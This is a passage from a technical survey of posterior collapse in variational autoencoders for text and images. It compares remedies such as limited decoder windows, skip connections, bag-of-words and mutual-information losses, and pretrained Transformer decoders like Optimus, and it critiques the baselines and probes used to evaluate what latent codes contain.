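The last step of the series suggests that depth matters. Yahoo texts average 78 words, so a 125-word window already covers the whole history for most of them. Extending it to 187 words adds little context, yet the KL term fell from 6.7 nats to 0.7. Without a code, the larger decoder also scored 1.1 nats worse as a language model than the 125-word decoder, which Yang and colleagues attribute to slight overfitting.

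How well a decoder fits text without a code doesn't determine whether its VAE collapses. Without a code, the LSTM was only 0.5 nats better than the 125-word convolutional decoder, but the LSTM's VAE had a KL term of zero while the convolutional VAE kept 6.7 nats. The encoder matters too. With the 187-word decoder, pretraining the encoder raised the KL term from 0.7 to 3.8 on Yahoo but lowered it from 2.7 to 2.2 on Yelp.

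Yang and colleagues presented their best model as the first VAE to beat an LSTM language model on text, scoring 332.1 nats on Yahoo to the LSTM's 334.9 (lower is better). But their LSTM was a weak baseline. In 2019, He and colleagues' plain LSTM reached 328.0 on Yahoo, better than any of the dilated models. On Yelp, the best dilated model scored 359.1, while the 2017 LSTM scored 362.7 and the 2019 LSTM scored 358.1. Yang and colleagues' LSTM VAE also seems poorly trained. Its code was empty, so it should have matched the plain LSTM, but it was 7.2 nats worse.

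These weak baselines don't affect the comparison of each convolutional decoder with and without a code. But they show that a short window lowers likelihood, and the code may not make up the loss. The VAE with a 15-word window was still 2.4 nats worse than the 125-word decoder without a code, even with 13.3 nats in its code.

The best window therefore depends on the purpose of the model. Yang and colleagues also trained versions that infer a text's topic, using 500 labelled Yahoo texts. As the window grew, accuracy fell from 65.5% with 15 words to 64.6% with 63 and 57.2% with 125, while the likelihood improved.

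### Choosing what the code holds in images

Chen and colleagues also used a small window, but to choose what the code would contain. Their PixelCNN decoder received only a small patch of neighbouring pixels, so that it would model texture and leave the overall shape to the code.

On images of handwritten digits, the code's KL term was 13.3 nats (19.2 bits), against 37.3 bits for the same VAE with a decoder that predicts pixels independently. Images decoded from the code kept the overall shape of the digit but often differed in small details such as stroke width.

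With colour photographs, the code kept fairly detailed shapes when the decoder's window was 4 × 2 pixels, but only rough ones when it was 7 × 4. The code often lost colour, probably because nearby pixels predict colour well. When Chen and colleagues gave the decoder only a greyscale version of its window, the code had to carry the colour, and the decoded objects were generally easier to recognise.

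A small window doesn't ensure that the code holds what a person would consider important. On Omniglot, whose characters vary more within small patches, some decoded images no longer showed the same character.

The code also improved the likelihood. On one version of the digits, the VAE scored 78.53 nats and the same PixelCNN without a code scored 87.55 (lower is better). On Omniglot the scores were 90.98 and 95.02. These VAEs also used a learned prior and free bits, so the limited decoder was only one of the measures that kept the code in use.

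*Auxiliary Guided Autoregressive Variational Autoencoders* argues that weakening the decoder makes little sense when data is plentiful and overfitting is unlikely, and that balancing the decoder against the code by hand takes careful tuning. These objections motivate methods that let the decoder condition on the whole history but encourage it to use the code.

### Skip connections from the code

In a deep decoder, the code usually enters at the bottom and its effect must pass through every layer to reach the output. Dieng, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Avoiding Latent Variable Collapse with Generative Skip Models*, feed the code into each layer directly:

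next hidden state = g(W · f(h) + V · z)

Here h is the current hidden state, f is the layer's usual function, g is a nonlinearity, and W and V are learned weights. The objective is still the ELBO.

Dieng and colleagues state a theorem that this decoder always has at least as much mutual information between data and code as the same decoder without the V · z terms. The theorem fails for some weights. If V · z cancels what the lower layers contribute, the output doesn't depend on the code, and removing the skip connections restores the dependence. But setting V to zero gives back an ordinary decoder, so adding skip connections can't reduce how much the decoder is able to use the code. Training may still produce a decoder that ignores it.

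Skip connections raised the KL term and the mutual information on images of handwritten digits, and their advantage grew with decoder depth. With a nine-layer PixelCNN, the codes formed clusters for seven of the ten digits, while the ordinary VAE's codes formed no meaningful groups. This fits the suspicion that depth contributed to the collapse of the 187-word decoder, which received the code with the word vectors at the bottom of the network.

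On Yahoo text, *Learning to Drop Out* reports a perplexity of 60.90 and a KL term of 15.05 nats for the skip model. It doesn't state whether this model also used the semi-amortised training that Dieng and colleagues tried alongside skip connections. Li and colleagues' plain LSTM had a perplexity of 60.75, so the skip model kept a large code with almost no loss in likelihood, but the code didn't improve the fit.

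### A second decoder without the history

Another way to keep the code in use is to train it on a second task without access to the earlier words. *Learning Discourse-level Diversity for Neural Dialog Models using Conditional Variational Autoencoders* (2017) introduced the bag-of-words loss for this purpose instead of using word dropout, because too high a dropout rate can hurt performance.

A small network predicts which words occur in the reply, ignoring their order. It outputs a single distribution over the vocabulary, and the loss is the sum of the negative log-probabilities of the reply's words:

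bag-of-words loss = −E[ Σₙ log p(xₙ | z) ]

In a dialogue model, this network also receives the preceding conversation, but never the earlier words of the reply. In the two-sentence corpus, the loss is 1.39 nats without a code and could fall to zero with an ideal code, regardless of what the main decoder does.

Qian and Cheung compared this loss with other methods on plain text:

| Method | Penn Treebank | SNLI | Yahoo |
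|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM language model | 102.85 | 33.41 | 348.95 |
| VAE, word dropout | 104.06 (0.03) | 33.55 (0.01) | 340.64 (0.63) |
| VAE, bag-of-words loss | 105.58 (4.35) | 37.00 (13.57) | 343.39 (10.13) |
| VAE, aggressive encoder training | 100.93 (4.84) | 33.10 (1.34) | 328.69 (6.65) |
| VAE, mutual-information term | 100.91 (4.86) | 33.13 (4.05) | 328.70 (6.70) |

*Negative log-likelihood for the LSTM and negative ELBO for the VAEs, in nats, with the KL term in brackets.*

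The bag-of-words loss raised the KL term on every corpus, but the model fitted the Penn Treebank and SNLI worse than the plain LSTM. The code did help the decoder on SNLI, contrary to Qian and Cheung's conclusion that it held nothing useful for reconstruction. In their results, subtracting the KL term leaves a reconstruction loss of 23.43 nats, about 10 below the LSTM's loss. The overall fit was worse because the KL term added 13.57 nats. On Yahoo, the LSTM is a poor reference because its loss of 348.95 nats is 21 nats worse than that of He and colleagues' LSTM.

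In dialogue, Fu and colleagues also found that the loss raised the KL term, but argued that cyclical annealing makes the loss unnecessary. *Using Domain Knowledge to Guide Dialog Structure Induction* (2024) still uses the loss but gives common words less weight, because phrases such as "can I" occur in every kind of dialogue and give the code little information. *DiffusionDialog* (2024) uses the original loss to make the code capture the overall meaning of a reply.

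*Auxiliary Guided Autoregressive Variational Autoencoders* applies the same idea to images. A first decoder uses the code to predict each pixel independently of the others, and its output becomes an extra input to a full-strength PixelCNN. The training objective includes the reconstruction losses of both decoders. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the best version scored 2.92 bits per dimension, the same as the best PixelCNN without a code.

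The most informative result in that paper comes from a control experiment that removed the auxiliary loss after the model had converged and continued training on the ordinary ELBO. The KL term fell to zero within about 2,000 steps. An encoder that lags behind the decoder can't explain this, because the encoder was already informative at the switch. With this decoder, training on the ELBO itself removed the code, as the coding argument predicts. Aggressive training on text also ends with the ordinary ELBO, yet there the model kept using the code. The outcome may therefore depend on how much the particular decoder still gains from the code.

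### Rewarding mutual information

By Hoffman and Johnson's split, the ELBO contains the mutual information I(x; z) with a minus sign. Qian and Cheung add it back with a weight α:

ELBO + α · I(x; z)

At α = 1 the penalty on information disappears. They chose α between 2 and 5, so each nat of information adds 1 to 4 nats to the objective, in addition to any reduction in reconstruction loss.

One remedy trains an additional network to estimate the mutual information between a sentence and its code. The network learns to give high scores to sentences paired with their own codes and low scores to sentences paired with other sentences' codes. How well it separates the two sets gives a lower bound on the mutual information, which the encoder learns to raise. This term does not require the decoder to use the information, although an informative code is easier for the decoder to learn from.

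The result matched aggressive encoder training to within 0.03 nats on all three corpora, but the mutual-information model generated more varied text. Qian and Cheung trained a 5-gram language model on 100,000 generated sentences and measured its perplexity on real ones. This perplexity is high when the generated sentences lack variety. On the Penn Treebank it was 400 for the mutual-information model and 842 for aggressive training. On Yahoo it was 185 and 844, respectively.

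### Training the decoder on its own output

In *Preventing Posterior Collapse with Levenshtein Variational Autoencoder*, Havrylov and Titov (2020) train the decoder to generate a sentence from the code, continuing from its own words instead of the true ones. They compare sentences by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sentence into another. At each step, an algorithm finds every next word that keeps the distance to the original sentence as small as possible, and the decoder learns to predict those words.

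Suppose the original sentence is "this pizza is very good" and the decoder has written "the". The best next words are "this" and "pizza". If the decoder then writes "risotto", the best next words are "this", "pizza" and "is". The decoder gets information about the original sentence only from the code, so ignoring the code leads to a large loss.

Havrylov and Titov usually mixed this loss with the ordinary one, and the results depended on the weights. On the Penn Treebank, equal weights gave a KL term of 11.73 nats but a perplexity of 80.19, worse than the 72.22 of a plain LSTM. Lowering the weight of the new loss to 0.15 reduced the perplexity to 72.11, but the KL term fell to 1.30.

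The new loss also changed how the decoder used its code. Havrylov and Titov compared their model with a VAE trained at a low KL weight, choosing versions with a KL term of about 19.3 nats on Yelp. The low-weight VAE's reconstruction accuracy fell faster over the course of a sentence, because it had learned to rely on correct earlier words and could not recover from its own mistakes.

### Writing on a canvas

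In *Generating Sentences Using a Dynamic Canvas*, Shah, Zheng and Barber (2018) use a decoder that fills a canvas, a grid with one slot for each word position, before it produces any words. An LSTM starts from the code and updates the canvas over 30 or 40 steps, without receiving the earlier words. At each step an attention mechanism selects which slots to update. The model then produces the words from left to right, each from its own slot, the code and a weighted average of the earlier words.

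An average of word vectors holds much less information than an LSTM's hidden state, so the decoder keeps only a reduced history. An earlier version that generated each word independently from the canvas lost consistency between neighbouring words.

On a large corpus of sentences from books, the canvas model without word dropout kept about 8 nats in the code and reached a perplexity of 37.4. An LSTM VAE with 30% word dropout kept 7.1 nats and reached 41.9. Adding the same dropout to the canvas model raised its KL term to about 14 nats but worsened its perplexity to between 39.6 and 39.9. Shah and colleagues did not report results for a version without a code, so we can't tell from their figures how much the code contributed and how much the canvas did.

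## What the latent code contains when it is used

Bowman and colleagues wanted a code for the global features of a sentence, so they set aside earlier recurrent models that had a separate latent variable at every time step. A code can escape collapse without capturing global features. For example, an encoder could copy the opening words of each sentence into the code until it had used up its free bits. The KL term and the mutual information would then look healthy, but the model would be no more useful than an ordinary language model, which can already continue from a given opening.

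### Where in the sentence the code helps

Bosc and Vincent (2020), in *Do sequence-to-sequence VAEs learn global features of sentences?*, tested whether real codes behave this way. They trained LSTM VAEs on four labelled datasets: AGNews (news topics), Yahoo (question topics), and Amazon and Yelp reviews (both sentiment). AGNews had 110,000 training documents and the others had 100,000 each. A single free-bits floor of 2 or 8 nats on the whole code kept the models from collapsing. The encoders used two remedies from earlier sections, pretraining as an autoencoder and max pooling.

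The reconstruction loss is a sum over word positions, so they averaged it separately at each position over sentences of 15 words and compared it with the loss of an LSTM language model of the same size. A collapsed VAE behaves like that language model, so any difference between the two losses comes from using the code.

On all four datasets, the gains were concentrated in the first couple of words and near the end of the sentence. With a floor of 8 nats, the loss at those positions was around 50% lower than the language model's. On Yelp with a floor of 2 nats, the VAE did worse than the language model from position 6 to position 13. In 2018, Kim and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the SA-VAE when they used gradients to find which words most influenced the code.

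The decoder receives the true earlier words, so information about them in the latent code cannot help it predict word i. A gain at position i must therefore come from information about word i or later words. Bosc and Vincent argue that most of this information is about word i itself, because words further apart are less strongly related.

That argument doesn't fully rule out a global code. A code that held only the topic would also help most at the start, before the earlier words had revealed the topic. Bosc and Vincent therefore had the VAEs reconstruct test documents from their codes and counted how often the first word and the length were correct. Their baseline was given only the true label and returned the most common first word and length for that label.

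With a floor of 8 nats and a pretrained encoder, the VAE recovered the first word of 56.6% of Yahoo documents, against 11.3% for the baseline. It also beat the baseline on Yelp (53.0% against 14.1%), Amazon (42.4% against 14.0%) and AGNews (29.6% against 12.9%). The VAE recovered the exact length of 33.7% of Yelp documents, against 9.7% for the baseline. On AGNews, whose documents are longer, it recovered the exact length slightly less often than the baseline (3.6% against 4.8%).

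The baseline is weak because the labels hold at most 2.3 nats, while the code holds 8. Any informative code of that size might predict first words better than a label does. The comparisons below, between codes of equal size, are stronger evidence.

### Why the first words

The training objective does not favor encoding a question's topic over encoding its first word. Yahoo has ten equally common topics, so the topic carries 2.3 nats of information. With a perfect autoregressive decoder, a code can reduce the reconstruction loss by at most the number of nats it holds, so encoding the topic reduces the loss over the whole question by at most 2.3 nats. Encoding 2.3 nats of information about the first word can reduce it by just as much.

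The first word is probably easier to learn to encode than the topic. The decoder has no earlier words to use when predicting it, so the loss is high and any hint about the word immediately reduces that loss. Knowing the topic lowers the loss a little on each of many words, and this benefit shrinks as the earlier words reveal the topic.

Bosc and Vincent suggest that the loss is highest on the first words early in training, so those words supply a large share of the gradient and push the encoder to store them. They didn't test this, but it would also explain why their next step, changing the decoder, reduced the memorisation.

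### Codes that predict topic and sentiment better

They tried three changes, each meant to make the beginning of the sentence less attractive to store:

- A bag-of-words encoder takes the largest value of each component over the word vectors, so it never sees the order of the words.
- A unigram decoder predicts one distribution over words for the whole document from the code alone. For text generation, they then discarded this decoder, froze the encoder and trained a new LSTM decoder on its codes.
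- A pretrained language model serves as a frozen encoder. Training adjusts only the layers that turn its averaged hidden states into μ and σ.

They then trained classifiers to predict the labels from sampled codes, using 5,000 labelled examples per class. The last two rows of the table give results for classifiers that take the text itself as input.

| Input to the classifier | AGNews | Amazon | Yahoo | Yelp |
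|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, encoder pretrained as an autoencoder | 83.1 | 27.7 | 36.7 | 83.3 |
| Code, same with max pooling | 82.5 | 34.1 | 36.3 | 83.3 |
| Code, bag-of-words encoder | 82.3 | 39.0 | 41.6 | 83.9 |
| Code, unigram decoder | 82.4 | 38.0 | 37.9 | 80.9 |
| Code, pretrained language model | 82.8 | 41.1 | 40.4 | 83.8 |
| First three words of the text | 71.9 | 29.7 | 19.1 | 82.4 |
| All words of the text | 89.0 | 48.9 | 63.0 | 96.5 |

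*Average F1 score over the classes, in percent. The unigram decoder's encoder is an LSTM with max pooling. The classifiers on text trained on the entire datasets.*

The variants made little difference on AGNews and Yelp, where the first three words already predict the label fairly well. News items, for example, often open with the name of a country, a company or an athlete. On Amazon and Yahoo the first words are much less predictive, and the bag-of-words encoder and the language model beat the two pretrained baselines by about 4 to 13 points. The code of the first baseline scored about as well as the first three words on Amazon and Yelp, but well above them on AGNews and Yahoo, so it held more than the opening words.

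With a KL floor but no pretraining, the ordinary LSTM VAE did much worse. It scored 14.1 on Yahoo, where guessing gives about 10, although its code held at least 2 nats.

The next table covers text that the models reconstructed from codes with a floor of 8 nats. Label agreement is the F1 score between the documents' true labels and the labels a separate classifier gives their reconstructions.

| Model | Amazon: first word | Amazon: agreement | Amazon: perplexity | Yahoo: first word | Yahoo: agreement | Yahoo: perplexity |
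|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder pretrained as an autoencoder | 42.4 | 24.5 | 44.5 | 56.6 | 23.8 | 48.8 |
| Bag-of-words encoder | 33.3 | 34.2 | 45.3 | 49.3 | 26.9 | 49.7 |
| Unigram decoder, then LSTM | 22.1 | 34.1 | 45.4 | 37.7 | 27.1 | 50.0 |
| Pretrained language model | 38.3 | 35.8 | 44.2 | 51.9 | 26.7 | 48.5 |

The unigram decoder reduced memorisation most but raised perplexity by about one point. The pretrained language model improved label agreement without raising perplexity, though it still recovered the first word of half the Yahoo documents. On Yahoo, label agreement improved by only about 3 points with any variant.

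The bag-of-words encoder recovered the first word surprisingly often, given that its input contains no word order. Bosc and Vincent suggest that it may detect capitalised words, but they didn't check. Changing the encoder mattered less than changing the decoder. With a unigram decoder, LSTM and bag-of-words encoders produced similar results.

The max-pooling remedy of Long and colleagues prevents collapse, but LSTM encoders can still memorise the opening of a document. In one Yelp model, 70 of the 512 hidden units reached their maximum at the same position in at least 80% of documents, and for 68 of them that position was the first word. These units store information about the opening.

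Some reconstructions show the practical effect. Given a review that calls a film horrible, the VAE with the pretrained encoder began its reconstruction "This is a great movie", keeping the first word but reversing the sentiment. The unigram variant with an LSTM encoder called the film "a waste of time and money". Bosc and Vincent chose these examples by hand, so they illustrate the quantitative results but are not additional evidence.

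### What Li and colleagues' probes measure

Li and colleagues judged the method combining a pretrained encoder, free bits and a warm-up more favourably. They trained a linear classifier to predict Yelp sentiment from the codes and ran several other tests on SNLI.

| Model | Sentiment, 100 labels | Sentiment, 10,000 labels | SNLI KL term | BLEU | Distance correlation | Loss after four swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
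| Plain autoencoder | 78.4 | 83.8 | – | 60.80 | 0.620 | 63.07 |
| VAE, ordinary training | 58.9 | 64.0 | 0.04 | 1.82 | 0.039 | 33.12 |
| VAE, cyclical annealing | 78.1 | 83.1 | 3.63 | 4.39 | 0.482 | 34.38 |
| VAE, aggressive training | 65.6 | 79.4 | 1.42 | 2.95 | 0.209 | 32.32 |
| VAE, one floor on the whole code | 73.3 | 79.5 | 7.14 | 8.07 | 0.242 | 36.77 |
| VAE, Li and colleagues' method | 83.8 | 89.5 | 7.60 | 8.62 | 0.683 | 30.85 |

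*Sentiment accuracy in percent; KL and loss in nats. The floors differ between the Yelp and SNLI tests.*

The sentiment test measures how well a simple classifier can predict a sentence's sentiment from its latent code. With 100 labels, the method scored as high as the plain autoencoder did with 10,000, and higher than any other VAE in the table did with 10,000. A plain autoencoder keeps far more information about each sentence, but nothing in its training encourages it to organize that information so that sentiment is easy to read off.

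BLEU measures how much of the original wording the decoder reproduces from the code, here by taking the most likely word at every step. The score of 8.62 should be compared with the collapsed VAE's 1.82 rather than with 60.80, because a code this small can't score much higher. A KL term of 7.6 nats can separate at most about 2,000 equally common groups of sentences. An LSTM uses about 33 nats to encode an SNLI sentence, so each group contains an enormous number of different sentences.

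The two papers mostly don't conflict. Li and colleagues asked whether sentiment can be read from the code on Yelp, and Bosc and Vincent found that it can, with an F1 score of 83.3 for much the same model. But on Bosc and Vincent's version of Yelp, the first three words alone gave 82.4, so a code could predict sentiment well there while mostly storing the opening words. On Amazon and Yahoo, the results show that the same method can capture little topic or sentiment.

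Studies disagree about how to test the latent code with a classifier. Li and colleagues' software gives the classifier the encoder's mean μ, while the decoder receives a noisy sample z. Bosc and Vincent trained a VAE with a pretrained encoder on Yelp until its KL term was about 0.0002 nats. A classifier on μ still reached an F1 score of 81.5, while one on z scored 49.6, which is chance.

The gap comes from the noise added in sampling. If that whole KL term came from shifts in the mean, μ would lie about 0.02 from zero. Suppose it is +0.02 for positive reviews and −0.02 for negative ones. A classifier can separate the two perfectly by rescaling μ. The sampled code z adds noise with a standard deviation of 1, so the best possible classifier on z is right only 50.8% of the time. The decoder also receives z, so it gets almost no information about sentiment.

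Sentiment accuracy from μ can therefore overstate what the decoder uses, especially for models with a pretrained encoder and little KL. Li and colleagues' best model had several nats in its code, so its score is weaker evidence but still counts. Bosc and Vincent also point out that Li and colleagues tuned the settings for the 100-label test on 10,000 labelled validation examples, so the test no longer relied on only a few labels.

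### Likelihood, reconstruction and smoothness

In a smooth code space, similar sentences have nearby codes, and the points between two codes decode to something sensible. Li and colleagues measured the first property by correlating the distance between two codes with the number of word edits between their sentences, over 100,000 pairs. Their method scored 0.683 and the plain autoencoder scored 0.620, which casts doubt on the idea that only a VAE learns a smooth space. Memorising sentence length also raises the score, because two sentences that differ by five words in length are at least five edits apart.

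They also swapped words in the input and measured the reconstruction loss. Without swaps, the autoencoder's loss was 8.7 nats and that of Li and colleagues' VAE was 26.5. After one swap the two were almost level, at 26.1 and 27.9, and after four the autoencoder's loss was 63.1. The collapsed VAE's loss stayed at 33.1 throughout, since it ignores its input. Robustness to noise is therefore informative about a code only when the code also improves reconstruction.

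Interpolation has the same weakness, because a fully collapsed decoder that always picks the most likely word would repeat one sentence at every point, which is the smoothest possible path. The autoencoder produced strings such as "girls riding in an area while not talk to dishes" between two codes drawn from the prior. Li and colleagues' model moved from a man with a cane walking down the street to people outside in a city, using only grammatical sentences, but in many of their examples it repeated the same sentence at neighbouring points.

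The KL term alone is a poor guide to what the latent code contains, as the two floor-based VAEs in the table show. Their KL terms differ by less than half a nat and their BLEU scores by about half a point, but their distance correlations are 0.242 and 0.683, and the loss on the sentence with four swaps is 6 nats higher under the single floor. A possible reason is that the single floor left its information in 6 active units, while the other method spread it over 32. The single-floor code would then have narrower distributions, and a small change in the input could produce a code that falls outside them.

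Raising the KL further improves reconstruction, but with diminishing returns. On SNLI, raising Li and colleagues' floor from 2 to 9 increased the KL term from 3.67 to 13.40 nats but lowered the reconstruction loss by only 7.45. The estimated NLL rose from 32.79, which is better than the plain LSTM's 32.97, to 33.42, which is worse than the LSTM's.

Reconstruction also improves mainly for short sentences. When Prokhorov and colleagues raised the KL target from 3 to 100 nats on Wikipedia, BLEU-4 over all sentences rose from 1.3 to 24.2. At 100 nats, BLEU-4 was 60.0 for sentences of up to ten words and 11.2 for those of 21 to 30 words. All 64 code dimensions were active, compared with 5 at 3 nats. As reported earlier, the sentences the 100-nat model generated from the prior were incoherent.

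The same mismatch affects edits to the code. *On Variational Learning of Controllable Representations for Text without Supervision* attributes failed edits to "holes" in the aggregate posterior, which are regions where the encoder never places codes and the decoder has therefore had no training. Moving a code to change one property of a sentence often puts it in one of these holes.

A higher KL can come with less of the desired information. In Bosc and Vincent's Yelp experiments, training with annealing and separate KL floors totalling 2 nats gave a final KL of 5.27 nats and a sentiment F1 of 74.0. Training with a single 2-nat floor and no annealing gave 2.27 nats and 78.6. Scores varied by up to 4 points between random initialisations, so the lower-KL code may not be better, but the higher-KL code was clearly no improvement.

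### What each measure of collapse misses

*Unifying Latent Collapse Metrics* (Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes, 2026) compared the usual measures of collapse on 180 image models from four families, including deterministic autoencoders. Its reference measure was the entropy of each dimension's mean μ across the dataset, which is low when the mean barely changes. In the 96 models where only some dimensions had collapsed, this measure and the active-units rule classified 52 of about 5,900 dimensions differently. The rule's threshold of 0.01 works because collapsed and informative dimensions are so far apart that almost any cut-off between them gives the same result.

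An encoder that returns the same distribution for every sentence can have a large KL term, as with the constant encoder in the first section.

Counting active units catches that case, but it can fail in both directions on the amount of information. For a dimension with constant σ, the mutual information between the input and the sampled code obeys

I(x; z) ≤ ½ ln(1 + Var(μ)/σ²)

Equality holds when μ has a Gaussian distribution. A dimension where μ has a variance of 0.005 is inactive under the rule. If σ is 1, this is correct, because the dimension holds at most 0.0025 nats. If σ is 0.01, it can hold 1.97 nats, and the rule is wrong. The ordinary KL penalty for such a small σ is about 4.1 nats, so this error is more likely in models with a weak penalty or none. Most of the 52 disagreements came from deterministic autoencoders, where no KL term sets the scale of the code.

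Mutual information accounts for the noise and ignores constant shifts, but estimates of it have an upper limit. On SNLI, whose test set has 10,000 sentences, that limit is probably ln 10,000, or 9.21 nats. Li and colleagues estimated 9.18 nats for the plain autoencoder and 8.80 for their VAE with the highest floor. The reconstruction losses were 8.7 and 22.3 nats, so the two codes differ greatly in how much they hold.

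These measures all show how much a dimension varies but not what the variation represents. Clapham and colleagues rescaled the collapsed dimensions of their models and found class labels in them. On images of toys, adding these dimensions to the active ones raised label accuracy from 54.1% to 60.5% in an ordinary VAE with a weighted KL term, and from 63.8% to 96.7% in a VAE whose encoder and prior receive the label as an input. With sampled codes instead of means, accuracy from the second model's collapsed dimensions fell to chance. Clapham and colleagues left open whether text models behave the same way, but Bosc and Vincent's nearly collapsed Yelp model had shown the same difference between means and samples.

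### Checks for a claim of "no collapse"

A paper that claims its text VAE has avoided collapse should report:

1. The KL term, with its unit, and an estimate of mutual information, with the sample size behind it. Bosc and Vincent note that most papers don't say whether their KL is in bits or nats, a difference of about 30%.
2. The importance-sampled NLL, next to that of a language model with the same decoder, training schedule and dropout.
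3. The reconstruction loss at each word position, next to the same language model's. A gain confined to the first words and the end points to memorisation.
4. How often reconstructions recover the first word and the length, compared with another code of the same KL.
5. Label prediction from sampled codes, not means, on several datasets. At least one should have labels that the first few words don't reveal, and any tuning should use only the labels the test allows.
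6. The labels of the reconstructions themselves, since a classifier can find information in the code that the decoder doesn't act on.
7. Sentences decoded from the prior, to expose regions of the code space that training never reached.

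## Transformer and pretrained language models as decoders

The decoders in the earlier sections were mostly small LSTMs or convolutional networks, which had to learn the language and how to use the code at the same time. Most language models are now Transformers, usually pretrained on large amounts of text. At each position, every layer of a Transformer uses an operation called attention to compare the current word with every earlier one and take a weighted average of their contents. The decoder can therefore look up any earlier word directly, instead of relying on a hidden state to summarise the past.

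### Starting next to the collapsed solution

An LSTM decoder trained from scratch goes through a period when its errors at different positions are correlated, so a latent code could help it. A pretrained decoder is past most of that period before the encoder's first update.

*Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* sets out the consequence for a model that answers a prompt x with a response y. One network draws a latent variable z given the prompt, and a generator built from a pretrained language model writes the response from x and z. The training loss is

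−log p(y|x) + KL(q(z|x, y) ‖ p(z|x, y))

This is the second form of the ELBO, with its sign reversed and a prompt added. Neither term depends on whether z explains any of the variation in y. If the base model already fits the responses, ignoring z gives the lowest possible loss, as in an ordinary VAE with a perfect decoder. The generator starts as a near copy of the base model, so training also starts near this solution.

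The argument is weaker when the decoder has to adapt to a new corpus. A model pretrained on general web text predicts restaurant reviews badly at first, and a code could correct some of its errors. But fine-tuning also teaches the decoder what the reviews have in common, without help from the code.

### Feeding a code to a Transformer

An LSTM can take the code as its initial hidden state, but a Transformer has no such state. Instead, a learned matrix can map the code to a vector the size of a word embedding. The model can then place this vector in front of the sentence, where every later position can attend to it, or add it to the embedding of each input word.

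*Optimus* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2020) compared versions of both in GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The "memory" scheme gives every layer its own extra position. GPT-2 has 12 layers with vectors of 768 numbers, so the matrix expands a 32-dimensional code into 12 × 768 = 9,216 numbers, one vector per layer. The "embedding" scheme adds a single 768-number vector to every input word.

They trained each version for five epochs on Yelp and the Penn Treebank. The memory scheme gave a clearly lower reconstruction loss per word, and using both schemes together was slightly better still late in training. They attribute the memory scheme's advantage to every layer being able to read the code directly, which is also the reasoning behind skip connections. The decoder can still ignore the code under either scheme, because it learns its own attention weights and can give the extra position a weight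 near zero.

A decoder can also read several codes through cross-attention, as a translation model does with the source sentence. Each position in the decoder computes a query, compares it with a key for each code, and averages the codes' values, weighted by how well the keys match. Felhi (2023), in *Interpretable Sentence Representation with Variational Autoencoders and Attention*, built two VAEs this way. In ADVAE, each sentence has several latent vectors, and changing one can alter, for example, only the subject of the sentence. QKVAE uses separate sets of latent variables for the keys and the values. The values come to encode mostly meaning and the keys mostly syntax, so new keys can turn an active sentence into a passive one with the same content. These edits are direct evidence that the decoder responds to its codes, which a KL term alone can't provide.

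### Optimus

Li, Gao and colleagues presented Optimus as the first large pretrained VAE for language. Its encoder is BERT, a Transformer that reads a sentence in both directions, and its decoder is GPT-2. Each has 12 layers and 110 to 117 million parameters. BERT and GPT-2 split text into sub-word tokens differently, so Optimus tokenises every sentence once for each network. BERT's input starts with a special marker, and a linear layer turns BERT's final hidden state at that marker into the latent code.

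They pretrained the joined model on about two million sentences from English Wikipedia, each at most 64 tokens long. One pass through the data took around 50 hours on eight GPUs.

To keep the latent code in use, they combined cyclical annealing with free bits. Pretraining ran through ten cycles, in which the KL weight β stayed at 0 for half the cycle, rose to 1 over the next quarter and stayed at 1 for the last quarter. Whenever β was above 0, the KL term of each latent dimension also had a floor of λ nats. For a new corpus, they fine-tuned the model for one epoch with one more cycle. They compared it with the original GPT-2, also fine-tuned for one epoch.

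| Model | Penn Treebank | Yelp | Yahoo | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 24.23 | 23.40 | 22.00 | 19.68 |
| Optimus, λ = 0.05 | 23.58 (3.8) | 21.99 (2.5) | 22.34 (5.3) | 13.47 (3.5) |
| Optimus, λ = 0.25 | 24.34 (6.0) | 22.20 (5.3) | 22.63 (7.4) | 14.08 (7.2) |
| Optimus, λ = 0.5 | 26.69 (7.6) | 22.79 (7.7) | 23.11 (8.9) | 16.67 (8.9) |
| Optimus, λ = 1 | 35.53 (8.2) | 24.59 (9.1) | 24.92 (9.2) | 29.63 (9.2) |

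*Perplexity, with the estimated mutual information in nats in brackets.*

Li, Gao and colleagues report that Optimus beats GPT-2 on three of the four corpora, but this holds only for the lowest floors. At λ = 0.5, the setting they recommend as a compromise, Optimus does better than GPT-2 on Yelp and SNLI and worse on the other two. At λ = 1 it does worse on all four. The mutual information at λ = 1 is close to 9.2 nats on three corpora, which is probably the ceiling of the estimate again.

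Optimus may not owe its gains over GPT-2 to the code. Its decoder had trained on two million separate Wikipedia sentences, while the comparison GPT-2 had not. On SNLI, the gap between perplexities of 19.68 and 13.47 amounts to at least 4 nats per sentence, with the KL term included. To explain that gap, a code carrying about 3.5 nats would have to lower the reconstruction loss by more than twice that amount. Yang and colleagues saw a ratio of only 1.6 with a decoder limited to 15 words of context. The decoder's extra training is a likelier explanation for much of the gap, but the paper doesn't test a model with the same pretraining and no code.

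The paper also compares these scores with those of LSTM VAEs, whose perplexities on the Penn Treebank are near 100, but the two sets of scores don't seem to use the same unit. The LSTM figures are per word, and those for Optimus and GPT-2 appear to be per sub-word token. If 23.58 were a per-word figure, the loss on a Penn Treebank sentence would be about 69 nats, which is 22 nats below the model's negative ELBO of 91.3. Encoder error would have to account for that gap, which is implausible with a KL term of 4.9.

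The loss per sentence avoids this problem. On the Penn Treebank, Optimus has a negative ELBO of 91.3 nats, well below the plain LSTM's exact loss of 101.0. GPT-2 has nearly the same perplexity as Optimus, so most of this improvement comes from the pretrained decoder. On SNLI, Optimus has a negative ELBO of 33.1 nats, about the same as the small LSTM's exact loss of 33.0.

Li, Gao and colleagues conclude that pretraining on a large corpus reduces collapse. Their experiments don't separate pretraining from the other remedies, since every run also used the KL floor and the cyclical schedule. At λ = 0.5, the 32 floors add up to 16 nats, and the KL term ended between 15.1 and 17.5 on all four corpora, about what the floor alone would produce. At λ = 0.05, the floors total only 1.6 nats and the KL term on the Penn Treebank was still 4.9, so the floor doesn't account for all of it. But that model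 trained at β = 1 for only the last quarter of one epoch, and in LSTM models the code sometimes lost its information slowly after annealing ended.

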